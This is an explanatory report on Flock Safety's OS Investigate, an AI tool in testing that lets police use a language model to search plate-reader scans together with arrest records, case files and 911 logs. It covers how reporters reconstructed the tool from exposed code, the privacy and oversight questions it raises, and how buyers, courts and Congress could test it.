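# Flock Safety's OS Investigate: joining plate scans and police records in one AI tool

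## Plate readers, police records and AI that can search them

OS Investigate is an AI tool for police investigators made by Flock Safety, an American company best known for roadside cameras that read license plates. An officer writes a request or edits a prepared one, and the software searches Flock's records of passing vehicles together with police files such as arrest records and 911 call logs. In August 2026, Flock was still developing the tool, which it had first called Nightshift, with a small group of police agencies. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two WIRED reporters, who worked out how it operates from files that Flock's login pages exposed, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*.

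### Flock Safety and its network

A plate reader is a camera system that photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, the place and the time. Police and vendors also call it an ALPR (automated license plate reader) or LPR. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, traces the technology to the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s, where it was meant to help with terrorism investigations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an estimate by the International Association of Chiefs of Police that about 40 percent of US law enforcement agencies used the technology in some form by 2022.

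Flock was founded in 2017 and is now the leading vendor. In its early years it focused on homeowners' associations and other private buyers as well as police departments. Its lower price helped it grow. Flock Safety (2025), in a set of answers for customers, says a traditional plate reader cost $10,000 to $40,000. An outdoor camera also usually needed power and data lines. *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes how Flock avoided the wiring by using solar power and a wireless connection.

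Stanley thought it mattered more that Flock sells a cloud service along with the hardware. Every customer's records go to servers that Flock manages, and a police department can search records from cameras that somebody else paid for. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that apartment complexes, hotels and malls buy cameras, but that it is mostly the police who look at them. Flock says each customer owns its data and decides whether to share it.

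In August 2026 Flock said it had more than 120,000 cameras across the country, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). That number can be checked against Flock's own device records, which a security researcher, Joshua Michael, downloaded in December 2025 through an access token that required no login and later published. A group that campaigns against the cameras counted 123,638 plate readers in service in those records, as DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) reports. Claims that the network is twice as large as Flock admits also count planned and decommissioned devices. Volunteers who log cameras they have seen on the street had mapped 115,062 by September 2026. The three counts come from different months, but they are close enough to treat 120,000 as sound.

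The camera count is a better guide to the network's size than the number of communities, because "community" has no fixed meaning here. The Next Web puts the cameras in more than 6,000 communities, while BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* puts them in more than 12,000. According to Young Americans for Liberty, another campaign group, Flock told the Washington Post that the network records roughly 20 billion scans a month. That is about 5,500 vehicles per camera per day. In 2022, according to Stanley, the company was in 1,400 cities and photographed a little over a billion vehicles a month.

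Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, but on December 2 the company told staff it would lay off about 28 percent of them, more than 350 people. A round of voluntary departures in October had already cut its workforce of around 1,600 by 18 percent. Primack (2026), in *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*, links the cuts to a series of controversies, including police misuse of the plate readers, that led some municipalities to cancel their contracts.

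### One car past one camera

Suppose a gray pickup with a roof rack drives past a Flock plate reader at 2:14 on a Tuesday morning. The camera detects motion and starts taking pictures in less than a tenth of a second. According to Jalopnik's *How Do Flock Cameras Work?*, it captures six to 12 frames, stores them briefly and sends them, encrypted, to an Amazon data center for government customers. Software turns the images into searchable text.

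The result is one plate scan. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) lists its contents: an image of the plate, an image of the vehicle, the plate number and issuing state, the date, the time, the camera's location, and "vehicle characteristics" such as color and make. According to a Flock Safety product sheet, these characteristics also include body type, decals, bumper stickers and accessories, and the software can work with plates that are partly visible, covered or missing. An officer who has a witness's description but no plate number can therefore search for the pickup by its roof rack.

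Flock's system also compares the plate with "hot lists" of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. Scans that don't match stay in the database too, which makes it possible to search a vehicle's past movements later.

A scan has no field for a name. A police lieutenant quoted in Flock Safety's *Here's the Data Police Actually Get* says the technology "doesn't know who is driving or who is in the car." The registered owner's name is in a state motor vehicle database, and the owner may not be the driver. BGR reports that the cameras can capture drivers and pedestrians, but Flock says it doesn't run facial recognition on them. The plate number can also be wrong. Flock describes incomplete or inaccurate readings as infrequent, withholds low-confidence readings, and tells users to check a reading before acting on it.

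Flock kept scans for 30 days by default until August 2026, when it announced a cut to seven. A department can choose another period where the law allows, and scans that an investigator preserves as evidence are kept longer. *Flock Safety FAQs*, from the police department in Addison, Texas, for example, gives a period of 30 days.

Addison has 65 of Flock's plate readers and 20 video cameras, two kinds of device that people often confuse in public arguments about the company. A plate reader produces still pictures and a row of data, and Flock Safety says that customers cannot watch a live feed from one. A video camera records whatever is in front of it, including people. Flock's main video model is the Condor, and the leaked device records list 13,231 of them in service. Flock Safety's *FlockOS*, a page about the software that puts a department's cameras, dispatch alerts and patrol cars on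 one map, quotes a police lieutenant whose colleagues zoom in on traffic stops as they happen. Flock has also advertised searches of footage by a person's appearance, with "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example.

Flock's statement that its plate readers do not identify people applies only to the plate readers. A company spokesperson called OS Investigate a separate product and said it would help investigators "work across information their agencies already have access to," according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*, which quotes WIRED. Anyone assessing OS Investigate should ask which of its published assurances about plate readers Flock will also make about this tool.

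### Dispatch logs, case files and arrest records

At 2:20 on the same morning, a resident near the camera calls 911 to report breaking glass. The call-taker types the details into a computer-aided dispatch system. According to Police1's *How to buy computer aided dispatch systems and records management systems*, such a system stores each call's phone number, address and type, along with the times the call came in, the dispatcher sent a unit and the unit arrived. A dispatch log is written quickly, and much of it is what a frightened or mistaken person said before any officer had checked it.

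The officer who answers the call writes a report, which becomes part of a case file. Case files are stored in a records management system. LEITSC (2009), a council that wrote technical standards for police software, defined this as an agency-wide system for storing, retrieving and viewing information about law enforcement operations. A case file holds more detail than a dispatch log, including the names of victims and witnesses as well as suspects, and detectives add to it over months.

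Oracle's *Records Management System Release Notes* describes software that copies the caller's name, phone number and location, along with the people involved, from the dispatch record into the case report. The report then moves from draft to submitted to approved. Copying saves retyping, but it can also carry a caller's mistake into a document that looks more definitive than the call did.

If police arrest someone for the break-in, the arresting officer also creates an arrest record with the person's name, the time, the place and the suspected offense. Jail staff then make a separate booking record, often in a system that belongs to the county sheriff rather than the police department. An arrest record is evidence that officers took a person into custody, but prosecutors may have dropped the charge the next week, and the police may never have updated their copy.

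These systems were developed for different jobs, often in different agencies. According to *Why Data Integration Is No Longer Optional in Policing*, an article in the trade magazine Officer, most departments run separate platforms for dispatch, case records, jail management and body-camera video, and one division sometimes cannot access another's data. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology found that local agencies across the state stored and managed their data independently, and that collecting it would have required new software to push it into a central repository.

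Money was another reason police could not see one another's records. Hollywood and Winkelman (2015), in *Improving Information-Sharing Across Law Enforcement*, a study for the research organization RAND, found that smaller agencies worried about the cost of the systems. They also concluded that commercial vendors had fought common standards for profit and competitive advantage. Vendors now have a reason to join the records themselves. The ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) describes Flock, Axon and Motorola Solutions as competing to build one system for a department's cameras, calls and records. Flock's version includes Nova, a data platform it announced in 2025.

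The old separation between systems was inconvenient for detectives, but it also protected privacy to some extent, although nobody designed it to. An officer who wanted to connect a passing car with a 911 call and an old arrest had to know where to look, have access to each system and take the time to search them.

### What joining records adds

Data fusion means joining records from separate sources so that people can search them as one. For example, a gym's door log shows that card 4471 opened the entrance at 6:10 every Tuesday evening for three months, and its membership list shows the name and Oak Street address of the woman who holds that card. Someone with both records can work out where she is on Tuesday evenings and when she is probably not at home, which neither record shows alone.

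The card number appears in both records and links them, so nobody had to collect anything new about her. A plate number can link police records in the same way. If the plate scanned on the pickup at 2:14 also appears in a case file from March, a search across scans and case files connects last night's truck with a person named in that investigation.

The software can also link records that share no number, by matching time and place. For example, the pickup passed at 2:14 and the 911 call came from a nearby house at 2:20. This link is much weaker than a matching plate because it applies equally to every other vehicle on the road at that hour, yet the two kinds of match can look alike on a screen. If the software misreads one character of a plate, all the records it then fetches may be accurate but about someone else.

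### How a language model uses functions

Until recently a person had to run each of these searches. In August 2025 Flock announced a tool that let police search records and images in plain language, as Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported. OS Investigate goes further and relies on a technique now common in commercial AI products.

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text. On its own it has no access to a police database. Developers provide access by giving the model a list of functions. A function is an operation, like a database search, that other software runs when the model outputs a request for it. Each entry gives the function's name, a short description of what it does, and the inputs it takes, such as a camera, a start time and an end time.

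Suppose a detective asks whether any gray pickup that passed the Elm Street camera between two and three on Tuesday morning appears in the department's burglary files. The model picks the function that searches plate scans and writes a short instruction specifying the camera, times, color and body type. Ordinary software runs the search and returns four scans. The model then picks a second function, which searches case files, and fills in the four plate numbers. One plate matches a burglary report from March, and the model includes the match in its answer to the detective.

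The answer can mislead even when every step in that chain works correctly. For example, the pickup may be in the March file because it belonged to the victim. A model can also pick the wrong function or take "Tuesday morning" to mean the wrong date, and the database will then return accurate results for the wrong query. In each case the detective sees a fluent sentence and needs the underlying records to check whether it is misleading.

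The model can only request a search. The software that runs the search can reject the request, for instance because the detective has no right to see sealed files. Limits can therefore be set in the list of functions the model gets, or in the checks on the server that runs them. The Next Web reports that the files WIRED examined included the tool's prompts and search forms, but not those server checks.

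A function in a product's code is good evidence that the developers intended the software to have an ability, since somebody had to name the operation and describe it for the model. But the function may be unfinished, switched off for most customers or blocked at the server, and Flock has said that the tool's capabilities may change before any wider release. The code also doesn't show how often officers use the function, which requires usage logs, or how well it works, which requires tests on cases where the right answer is already known.

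## What the website code shows and what it cannot show

WIRED published its report on Tuesday, August 18, 2026, according to The Next Web, or the next day, according to Gizmodo. The reporters, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, worked with a security and privacy researcher who uses the pseudonym Buchodi. None of them could open the tool. They collected files that Flock's login pages had exposed and built a mock-up of the interface from the code.

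Much of a modern web application runs in the visitor's browser. The company's server sends the browser the code that draws the screens, sometimes including screens that a visitor would see only after logging in. The code the reporters examined contained prompts, search forms and the order in which Flock meant officers to use them. Police records stay on the server, along with the software that decides who may search them, so the browser code cannot show what the records contain, how that software makes its decisions or whom it has refused.

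WIRED also asked police officers what they thought of the software. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* quotes Noel Pichardo, a former officer who reviewed the software and its prompts and thought it sounded "completely insane." An anonymous serving officer was "slightly uncomfortable" with the search for witnesses but said police need every tool available. Buchodi expected the tool to flag many innocent activities but thought it might still be quite useful to investigators. All three were commenting on what the tool appears designed to do, since none of the published accounts includes results from a real search.

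There is some reason to trust the method. WIRED later used browser code to reconstruct part of the search interface that police already use, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, published on September 6. In that reconstruction, an open-ended search for almost anything in the picture works only with a full video camera. Flock similarly says in its 2025 product summary that officers can search for people's characteristics on video feeds but not on plate-reader feeds. That is only one point of agreement, and it concerns a finished product rather than one still in testing.

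### The 45 functions and 69 prompts

In *This Flock AI Tool Finds You Without A Name Or Plate*, an article for the Daily Caller News Foundation, Kresak (2026) reports that the code WIRED reviewed listed 45 functions available to OS Investigate, which reach plate scans, camera metadata (information about the cameras), arrest records, case files and 911 dispatch logs. The Next Web also lists ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Neither outlet lists all 45 functions.

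The number of functions doesn't show how many databases the tool can search. A developer can write three functions for one database, to search it by plate, by camera and by date, or one function that searches five databases at once. Some functions may only draw a map. A tool with 45 functions could therefore have access to fewer records than a tool with ten. An auditor would learn more from a list of the records each function reads, the inputs it accepts and who can switch it off.

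Gizmodo reports that there are 69 prewritten prompts and that officers can edit each one before submitting it. The Next Web reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined focus on patterns, and that 14 need no plate, name or physical description, only a place, a period and a behavior. The 14 seem to be among the 19. If so, about a fifth of the 69 prompts can start without a known vehicle or person, and 50 are not mainly about patterns. Reporters have written little about those 50.

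These proportions don't show how officers would divide their time. An officer could use one prompt every day and never use the others, or edit an ordinary prompt into a pattern search. The prompts are better evidence of Flock's intentions, since 14 prompts of this kind are hard to explain as a leftover experiment.

The published examples of these prompts are about where a vehicle went, when, and which other vehicles were nearby. Some headlines misleadingly refer to "how they drive" or "driving habits," which suggests that the software studies speed or braking.

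### What stayed on Flock's servers

The code did not show the model's underlying instructions, according to The Next Web. Companies usually give a language model standing instructions, sent with each user's request, that describe its job, what to refuse and how to word its answers. The code therefore does not show whether Flock instructs the model to refuse searches unrelated to a crime or to label every result as a lead.

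This gap weakens one of the best-known criticisms of the tool. Chad Marlow, an attorney at the ACLU, told WIRED that police "don't seem to have any limitations on the prompts" and could therefore lead the AI toward the answer they want. He was right to say "seem," because the mock-up shows what an officer can type, but a limit could be in the hidden instructions or in the checks on Flock's servers. The mock-up has no server behind it, so every form in it looks as though it would work. Marlow also said that "Do you see any criminal patterns" and "Find me criminal patterns" will produce different results. That could be true whatever the server allows, and it is easy to test.

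The code also cannot show which records a particular department has connected. A function that searches case files is no use to a department that hasn't given Flock access to them, so two agencies with the same software could be able to search very different records.

The tool's actual use and accuracy are also unknown. The published accounts contain no log of officers' searches, no count of leads that turned out right or wrong, and no report of an arrest that began with the tool. The coverage doesn't include the names or number of the agencies testing it.

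### Flock's answer, and what it had already told police

Flock replied to WIRED through a spokesperson, Paris Lewbel. According to The Next Web and Gizmodo, the company said that:

- OS Investigate is in development with a small group of law enforcement partners.
- It is a separate product from the plate readers.
- It should help investigators work across information that their agencies can already access.
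- Its capabilities and interface may change before a wider release.

Engadget quotes Flock as saying that the current capabilities "may not reflect" what it eventually sells. Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. That doesn't confirm each one, but a company under this much criticism had strong reason to correct a serious mistake.

The warning about changes is fair, though Flock could add pattern prompts as well as remove them. The "separate product" point is less useful to a buyer. Flock may sell the tool separately, but the tool searches scans from the plate readers, and Kresak reports that it is hosted on FlockOS, the company's map-based platform. The point about existing access may also be accurate, but a department can often search scans from cameras that other agencies own, so "access" covers far more than its own files. That point also omits what an officer can learn only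 after the software has joined the records.

Flock had described much of this a year earlier. *Amplified Intelligence* (Langley, 2025), a post on the company's website, introduced the tool as "Night Shift" and invited agencies to sign up for early access. In the chief executive's example, an investigator notices that suspects carry stolen goods across the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night, and describes this to the software. The software looks for matching vehicle activity, runs further searches and returns a list of leads before the next shift.

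That search starts from a place, a time and a behavior. Flock has therefore publicly described the ability that critics find most troubling, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on leaked code. But Langley's investigator already knows about a crime, while some of the prompts WIRED found don't require one.

*Up close*, an article by Perry that Flock sponsored on Police1, describes a live demonstration Langley gave at the 2025 conference of the International Association of Chiefs of Police in Denver. Langley said an investigator looking into armored truck robberies could search every camera in the city, identify cars following the trucks and check police records for earlier arrests, all in under a minute. Perry says the software runs its searches through Nova, Flock's data platform. In its 2025 product summary, Flock Safety says Nova brings together dispatch, case management, jail and plate-reader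 systems, as well as public information.

Flock's own marketing supports most of Kresak's list of data sources. It's much weaker evidence of how well the tool works, because Langley chose the examples and the audience was potential customers.

### No sign of a release by December 2026

There was no sign of a general release by early December 2026. Flock first showed the tool at Flock Forward, its annual product event, in August 2025. On the 2026 event page, as of October 24, Flock advertised webinars on following vehicles across jurisdictions and on answering questions from city councils, but did not mention OS Investigate.

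This is weak evidence about the test. Flock may be continuing it quietly, may have renamed the tool again, or may have moved parts of it into another product. A vendor can also switch on a function for an existing customer without announcing it. A council that wants to know whether its police are taking part should ask them directly.

Several public statements have nevertheless treated the tool as already in wide use. The OECD's *Flock Safety's AI Surveillance Tool Enables Widespread Driver Tracking and Rights Violations* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a monitor of AI incidents, describes OS Investigate as deployed across 6,000 US communities and links it to stalking. The 6,000 figure refers to communities with Flock cameras, and the stalking reports are about officers who misused the existing plate-reader searches. Nobody has published evidence of an officer using OS Investigate to stalk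 someone.

The table sorts the main claims by the best evidence for each. "Confirmed by Flock" means the company or its chief executive has said so publicly.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is in testing with a small group of agencies | Confirmed by Flock | Lewbel's statement to WIRED |
| It can search plate scans and arrest records together | Confirmed by Flock | Langley's demonstration, in Perry |
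| It can start from a pattern, without a plate | Confirmed by Flock | Bay Bridge example, in Langley |
| It has 45 functions and 69 prewritten prompts | Shown by the code | Kresak; Gizmodo |
| It has prompts that need no plate, name or description | Shown by the code | The Next Web |
| It can draw on ballistics results and commercial identity databases | Shown by the code | The Next Web |
| An officer can get from a movement pattern to a witness's name and address | Inferred by reporters | Engadget; no published test of the whole chain |
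| Flock's servers block improper searches | Unknown | The checks were not in the exposed files |
| Its leads are usually right | Unknown | No published tests |
| Officers rely on it in real cases | Unknown | No published logs |

### How a buyer or a court could find out

A police department considering the tool can ask for a demonstration, but it should choose the cases itself. A demonstration on the vendor's sample data would add little to what the code already shows. Closed cases with known answers are more useful, especially if the department includes some in which no vehicle in the data fits, to see whether the software reports no match or offers a name anyway. The department should also work from an ordinary officer's account and try some requests that its policy forbids, to see whether the server rejects them, which WIRED's reporters could not determine. Entering both of Marlow's sentences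 with the same data would test how much the wording matters.

One afternoon of testing can't establish an error rate. That takes many cases and, ideally, an evaluator who works for neither Flock nor the buyer. In March 2024 the ACLU named Flock as an example of a company that refused independent review of its product, according to IPVM, a publication that covers security equipment. Before signing, a buyer can add a contract term that gives it the right to test the tool and publish the results.

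The contract can also list the functions Flock will switch on and the record systems it will connect, and require notice before either list changes. It can require Flock to show the buyer the model's instructions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. People outside the department may be able to read the contract. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*, for instance, says the city's agreement with Flock and its terms are a public record. But a free trial might never produce a purchase contract, so a records request should also cover trial agreements and emails. It should include the names "Nightshift," "Night Shift" and "OS Investigate," since documents from 2025 will use the older names.

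Flock's FreeForm search, which lets officers describe what they are looking for in their own words, provides a good precedent for using usage logs. Flock's advertising had already shown that officers could search for people this way. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* used search data to show that departments had looked for specific people at least hundreds of times, with descriptions such as "person on skateboard." Some of the searches mentioned race.

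A useful log for OS Investigate would need more detail than a log of plate searches. It should contain the officer's final wording, each function the model requested, the inputs the model filled in, the records returned and the answer shown on the screen. George Cheng, whose company Code Four sells AI software for analyzing case evidence, told Kresak that an audit trail should separate the machine's work from the human's. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the officer or the model chose to search for a particular person.

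Langley has said that a person can recreate everything the tool does, and that nobody can tell a court "The AI said he's a suspect." A defense lawyer can test this claim by asking for the steps in the client's case. Recreating those steps later may be difficult, because most of the scans behind a search would soon be deleted under the seven-day default that Flock announced in August 2026, and a language model may not choose the same functions twice. The log therefore has to preserve the original results. The lawyer also has to know that police used the tool, and an investigator who then checks a lead by ordinary means may write up only that check.

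Congress could get answers that cover every customer. On August 26, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Langley requesting documents by September 8. The letter, included in his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), is about the camera network and doesn't name OS Investigate. But Hawley's requests are broad enough to be relevant, since they include files on the cameras' accuracy and on any data Flock collects besides license plates, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Flock does not appear to have published a reply. If Langley refuses, Hawley could seek a subpoena, but he would need the agreement of the subcommittee's Democratic leadership.

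## Which police records the tool can reach

Between them, Kresak and The Next Web name six kinds of record that police or their cameras create: plate scans, camera metadata, arrest records, case files, dispatch logs and ballistics results. The tool can also use commercial databases about people, but police don't write those records and can't correct them.

### What each record adds

A plate scan shows that a vehicle passed a camera at a certain time, and several scans of one plate show part of a route. Scans were useful to police before anyone joined them to other records. Schneier, in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes an account of a 2024 presentation in which Flock offered searches for vehicles moving together. The City of Raleigh credits Flock with helping its police clear 134 cases in 2025, 92 of them by arrest, although officers might have cleared some of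 the 134 without it.

Plate scans don't show the driver or anything that happens between cameras. Criminals also move plates between vehicles. In a press release, Flock Safety (2025) announced a feature that flags any plate its cameras have recorded on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days.

Most scans are also deleted quickly. An OS Investigate prompt quoted by Gizmodo covers the past 14 days unless the officer changes it. In a department that accepts Flock's new default of keeping scans for seven days, that search would cover one week of the department's own scans, plus any older ones that other agencies had kept and shared. An officer could easily mistake the results for two full weeks of scans.

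Camera metadata helps explain such gaps. The published accounts don't list its contents, but a useful version would give each camera's position, the direction it faces and the hours when it was working. If no camera recorded the gray pickup after 2:14, the driver may have parked, or the next camera may have been offline. Metadata can also be misleading, as with Flock's leaked device records, which included planned and decommissioned cameras. Even perfect metadata can't make up for uneven coverage. If two people drive equally far, police will have more scans of the one who lives near more cameras.

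Arrest records show whom police have taken into custody, when, and on suspicion of what. They don't always include a plate, so connecting them to scans may take another record, such as a vehicle registration. Once the software makes that connection, an officer can go from a passing car to its owner's past arrests, or from a list of arrested people to their cars. The Next Web describes a prompt that starts with people arrested more than twice in two years. That would include someone whose three arrests all ended in dropped charges, and the software can't distinguish that person from someone with three convictions unless the department has also connected court outcomes.

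Case files contain what police have written about an incident, and a plate number in one links directly to the scans, but a search result may show the number without the reason an officer wrote it down. "Case files" may also cover more than investigations of crimes. In its June 2026 white paper, the ACLU lists records that departments now hold digitally, including traffic tickets, protection orders, reports of suspicious activity, calls to tip lines and field interview cards, which officers fill in after questioning someone. The ACLU also points out that police frequently investigate people they never charge, and store information about those people's families, neighbors and coworkers. A buyer should ask which of these records the case-file functions can read.

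A dispatch log shows who called for help, when and from where, which gives a plate search a starting place and time. But the call may come long after the crime. A resident who hears glass break will probably phone at once, while one who comes home at 2:20 to a broken window may be reporting a break-in from the previous evening. A search for vehicles that passed between 2:10 and 2:20 would then miss the burglar and return only unrelated vehicles.

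According to Engadget, police could use the tool to find vehicles near a crime and then to check dispatch logs, case files and commercial records for the name and address of a possible witness. Someone who once called 911 could be easier to find because of that call.

The Next Web mentions ballistics results but does not describe them. In police work, the term usually refers to comparing bullets or cartridge cases to see whether the same gun was fired at two scenes. An officer could combine a match with plate scans to find vehicles that passed cameras near both shootings. A computer match is provisional until an examiner compares the items under a microscope. Even a confirmed match identifies only the gun, which may have changed hands between the shootings.

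### From Nova to OS Investigate

Flock announced its data platform, Nova, on February 13, 2025, and opened early access the same week. In the press release, Flock said investigators were spending hours searching separate systems, and promised to bring its own data, dispatch records, case records and publicly available information into one interface. According to Flock Safety's *Flock Nova* (2025), a post from the same day, the company's existing tools mainly helped police analyze evidence about vehicles, while Nova would also let investigators link people and places.

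In May 2025, 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* described leaked slides, chats and meeting audio. According to one internal message, Nova supported 20 data sources that agencies could switch on or off. OS Investigate's 45 functions are operations, not data sources, so the two numbers can't be compared. The switches matter more to a council than the number of sources, since two departments with the same product could turn on very different ones.

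404 Media also reported that Flock planned to use data from breaches. Flock replied on May 30 in Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) that it had decided against supplying such data. The reply also sets out who provides what:

- Flock supplies plate-reader data, public records and open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can find, mostly online.
- The agency can connect its own case records, dispatch system and jail data.
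- Other agencies can add any of these if they agree to share.

A department can therefore control which of its own files Nova can search. For example, it can connect dispatch records but leave out case files, or limit certain users to certain kinds of data.

Flock also says Nova queries the original systems in real time, which reduces the need to keep copies. This design is sensible because if a clerk corrects an arrest record, later searches should return the corrected version. But Flock says in its launch post that Nova automatically builds "complete case dossiers" from 911 calls, plate alerts and video. If a dossier keeps what it collects, it could preserve a plate scan after the camera system has deleted it, or an uncorrected arrest entry after a clerk has fixed the original. A buyer should ask where Nova stores dossiers and when it deletes them.

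Flock Intelligence, the company's plain-language search tool, followed on August 7, 2025, the same month Flock first showed Nightshift. Bloomberg Law reported that it brought up a few dozen relevant images in seconds. Flock also sells a package called Investigate, which it markets to small departments in *Big City AI Tools on a Budget*. OS Investigate is not among the package's listed contents, despite the similar name. The table shows what is public about how these products relate to OS Investigate.

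| Product | What it brings together | Known connection to OS Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| FlockOS | Video, plate scans, dispatch and case records, and gunshot alerts on one map | Hosts the tool, according to Kresak |
| Nova | Plate scans, case, dispatch and jail records, and public information | Runs the tool's searches, according to Perry |
| Flock Intelligence | Records and images, through plain-language search | Not public |
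| Investigate bundle | Traffic analytics, extra plate-reader features, FreeForm search and "Nova OSINT" | Not public |

It is also not publicly known whether a department must buy Nova to use OS Investigate, or whether switching off a source in Nova makes it unavailable in OS Investigate. The product names do little to clarify this. The undated Flock Safety page *The Future of Public Safety Technology is Almost Here* invites agencies to join a waitlist for Nova, which other agencies began using in early 2025. Another Flock Safety page has "Nova" in its web address but describes FlockOS.

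Flock promises buyers of the bundle the latest technology "automatically," with "No extra procurement." Flock hasn't said that OS Investigate will reach them this way, but if it does, a council that approved a package of camera software could see its police get a much more powerful tool without another vote. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the council's consent for new functions, not only notice of them.

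### Searching records that other agencies share

A department knows what the codes in its own case files mean, can correct mistakes in them, and follows rules set by its own officers and council. None of this is true of another department's files. Suppose the pickup's plate appears in a neighboring town's records under the label "involved." That town may use the label for everyone an officer spoke to, but a detective elsewhere may take it to mean a suspect. If the town later seals the file, a copy may remain in the detective's case.

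Nova lets agencies share dispatch and case records across jurisdictions through an opt-in agreement, according to Flock's press release. Two departments can then discover that they are investigating the same person before their officers get in each other's way, which police call deconfliction. Flock says OS Investigate works across information that agencies "already have access to," which could therefore include other towns' case files as well as their plate scans. It is not publicly known whether the tool can search those files.

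A case in Pflugerville, Texas, shows what can go wrong when police share plate scans. In August 2026, a resident filed a records request that revealed hundreds of outside agencies with unauthorized access to the city's Flock data, according to a list of incidents kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm. The city shut down its cameras and covered them. The information was in the city's own system, but officials learned of the problem only through the resident's request.

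An agency can also give others access that it was not meant to share. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found that local police ran plate searches for federal immigration officers, whose agency had no formal contract with Flock. A town that shares records with a neighboring department therefore trusts that department's officers not to search on behalf of others.

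An agency can share more than plate scans with another agency. The ACLU describes a Flock training video, obtained by its Massachusetts branch, that shows a checkbox for sharing an agency's video system, which can include live video.

Flock has since added controls. Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* told customers that officers have had to choose an offense type for every search since December 2025, and that a search containing a blocked keyword will not query the agency's data. Fortune (2026) reports that changes announced in August 2026 will also let customers choose the offenses for which outside agencies can search their data. A town could then allow outside searches only for homicide. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of the August changes depend on customers to enforce them.

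These controls were designed for plate-reader searches, and a department should ask whether they would also protect its case files and dispatch logs. The offense menu doesn't suit OS Investigate well, because an officer whose prompt doesn't start from a crime has no obvious offense to choose. Picking a plausible one would make the search look more justified in the records than it was.

### Saving hours by relying on one company

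In its launch post, Flock argues for joining records with the example of a burglary case in which one system holds a witness's partial plate number and another holds an officer's description of the suspect. Nobody connects the two, and the burglar commits another burglary. Flock Safety's *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* (2025) gives a more hopeful example. A detective investigating burglaries in three towns receives a partial name and, within five minutes, links it to a vehicle, an address and three open cases.

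The company wrote both examples, but the problem is real. Flock Safety's *The Impact of Data-Driven Solutions in Crime Solving* (2025), by an author with nearly 30 years in law enforcement, describes officers losing time searching several systems for one answer. The trade press and RAND's researchers have also described this separation between police databases. Flock's launch announcement includes no measurement of the time saved. A department could measure it by timing the same searches on a set of closed cases, first in the separate systems and then in the joined one. The measurement should include the time officers spend checking results, because a partial name can match several people and five minutes is not long to rule out the wrong ones.

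Joining records could also improve oversight if someone reviews the logs. Flock says Nova permanently records every action in an audit trail. An officer who looks up a former partner in four separate systems leaves traces in four places, if those systems keep logs at all. A single trail would show the searches together.

The ACLU's white paper, by Jay Stanley with Lauren Yu, is about the company that runs the joined system. Flock and its rival Axon both want to provide an "operating system" for police departments. A phone's operating system runs all the other software and can usually see and control what each app does. The companies are vague about what the term means for police, but Stanley and Yu take it to mean that one business would handle most of the data flowing through a department, including the names of people under investigation.

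Stanley and Yu list ways in which a company could misuse that position, such as looking up critics, journalists, regulators or competitors. Most of these are hypothetical, but they also give an example from Dunwoody, Georgia, where a resident obtained documents indicating that Flock employees had unrestricted access to live video and regularly watched it, including footage from a Jewish community center's pool and gymnastics area. Flock says its employees access customer data only in tightly controlled and audited circumstances. The documents concern cameras and don't show that anyone at Flock has read a case file, but they are a good reason to ask for proof of those controls.

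The problem is harder if police suspect the company itself, or one of its employees, of a serious crime, because investigators would be keeping their notes on a system the company runs. Stanley and Yu argue that a contract forbidding the company to look at the notes is of limited help, since a company that builds the software can also build in access that customers can't detect.

Stanley and Yu's preferred remedy is end-to-end encryption, in which the department encrypts its data before uploading it and only the department holds the key. The company could then store the data but not read it, search it or run AI on it, so a department could not use this protection with a version of OS Investigate that runs on Flock's servers. Stanley and Yu suggest that departments do the analysis on their own computers, using AI models that anyone can download. They argue that these models are improving fast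 and should be good enough for anything police need.

A small department would still need people to install and maintain the software. Stanley and Yu accept that a large company is likely to secure data better than all but the biggest police departments. Their plan would partly avoid this problem by leaving encrypted storage to the company.

Dependence on one supplier is a more ordinary risk, and a council can do more about it. A department that gets its cameras, dispatch software and case records from one company has to replace all of them if it leaves. Flock made its main software interfaces free to police agencies in February 2025, which makes it easier to connect other companies' products. Before signing, a department should check that it can export its records in a format another system can read.

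### Axon and Motorola

Rejecting Flock wouldn't settle these questions, because its main rivals are joining records too. Axon, formerly Taser, sells body cameras and stores the footage as evidence. Axon and Flock were partners until they fell out publicly in early 2025. They now compete in plate readers, drones, 911 services and software for real-time crime centers, where staff follow incidents as they happen. Axon has connected its own plate-reading cameras to this kind of software, according to The Next Web.

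Motorola Solutions may be at least as well placed as Flock to build an "operating system," though it doesn't use that phrase. It owns the plate-reader company Vigilant and sells body cameras, dispatch services and an AI product that drafts police reports. Its *What's new with Flex* (2026) shows dispatch, mapping, case records and jail management in a single product line. Motorola also advertises AI that combines 911 audio, camera footage and radio transcripts from across an agency.

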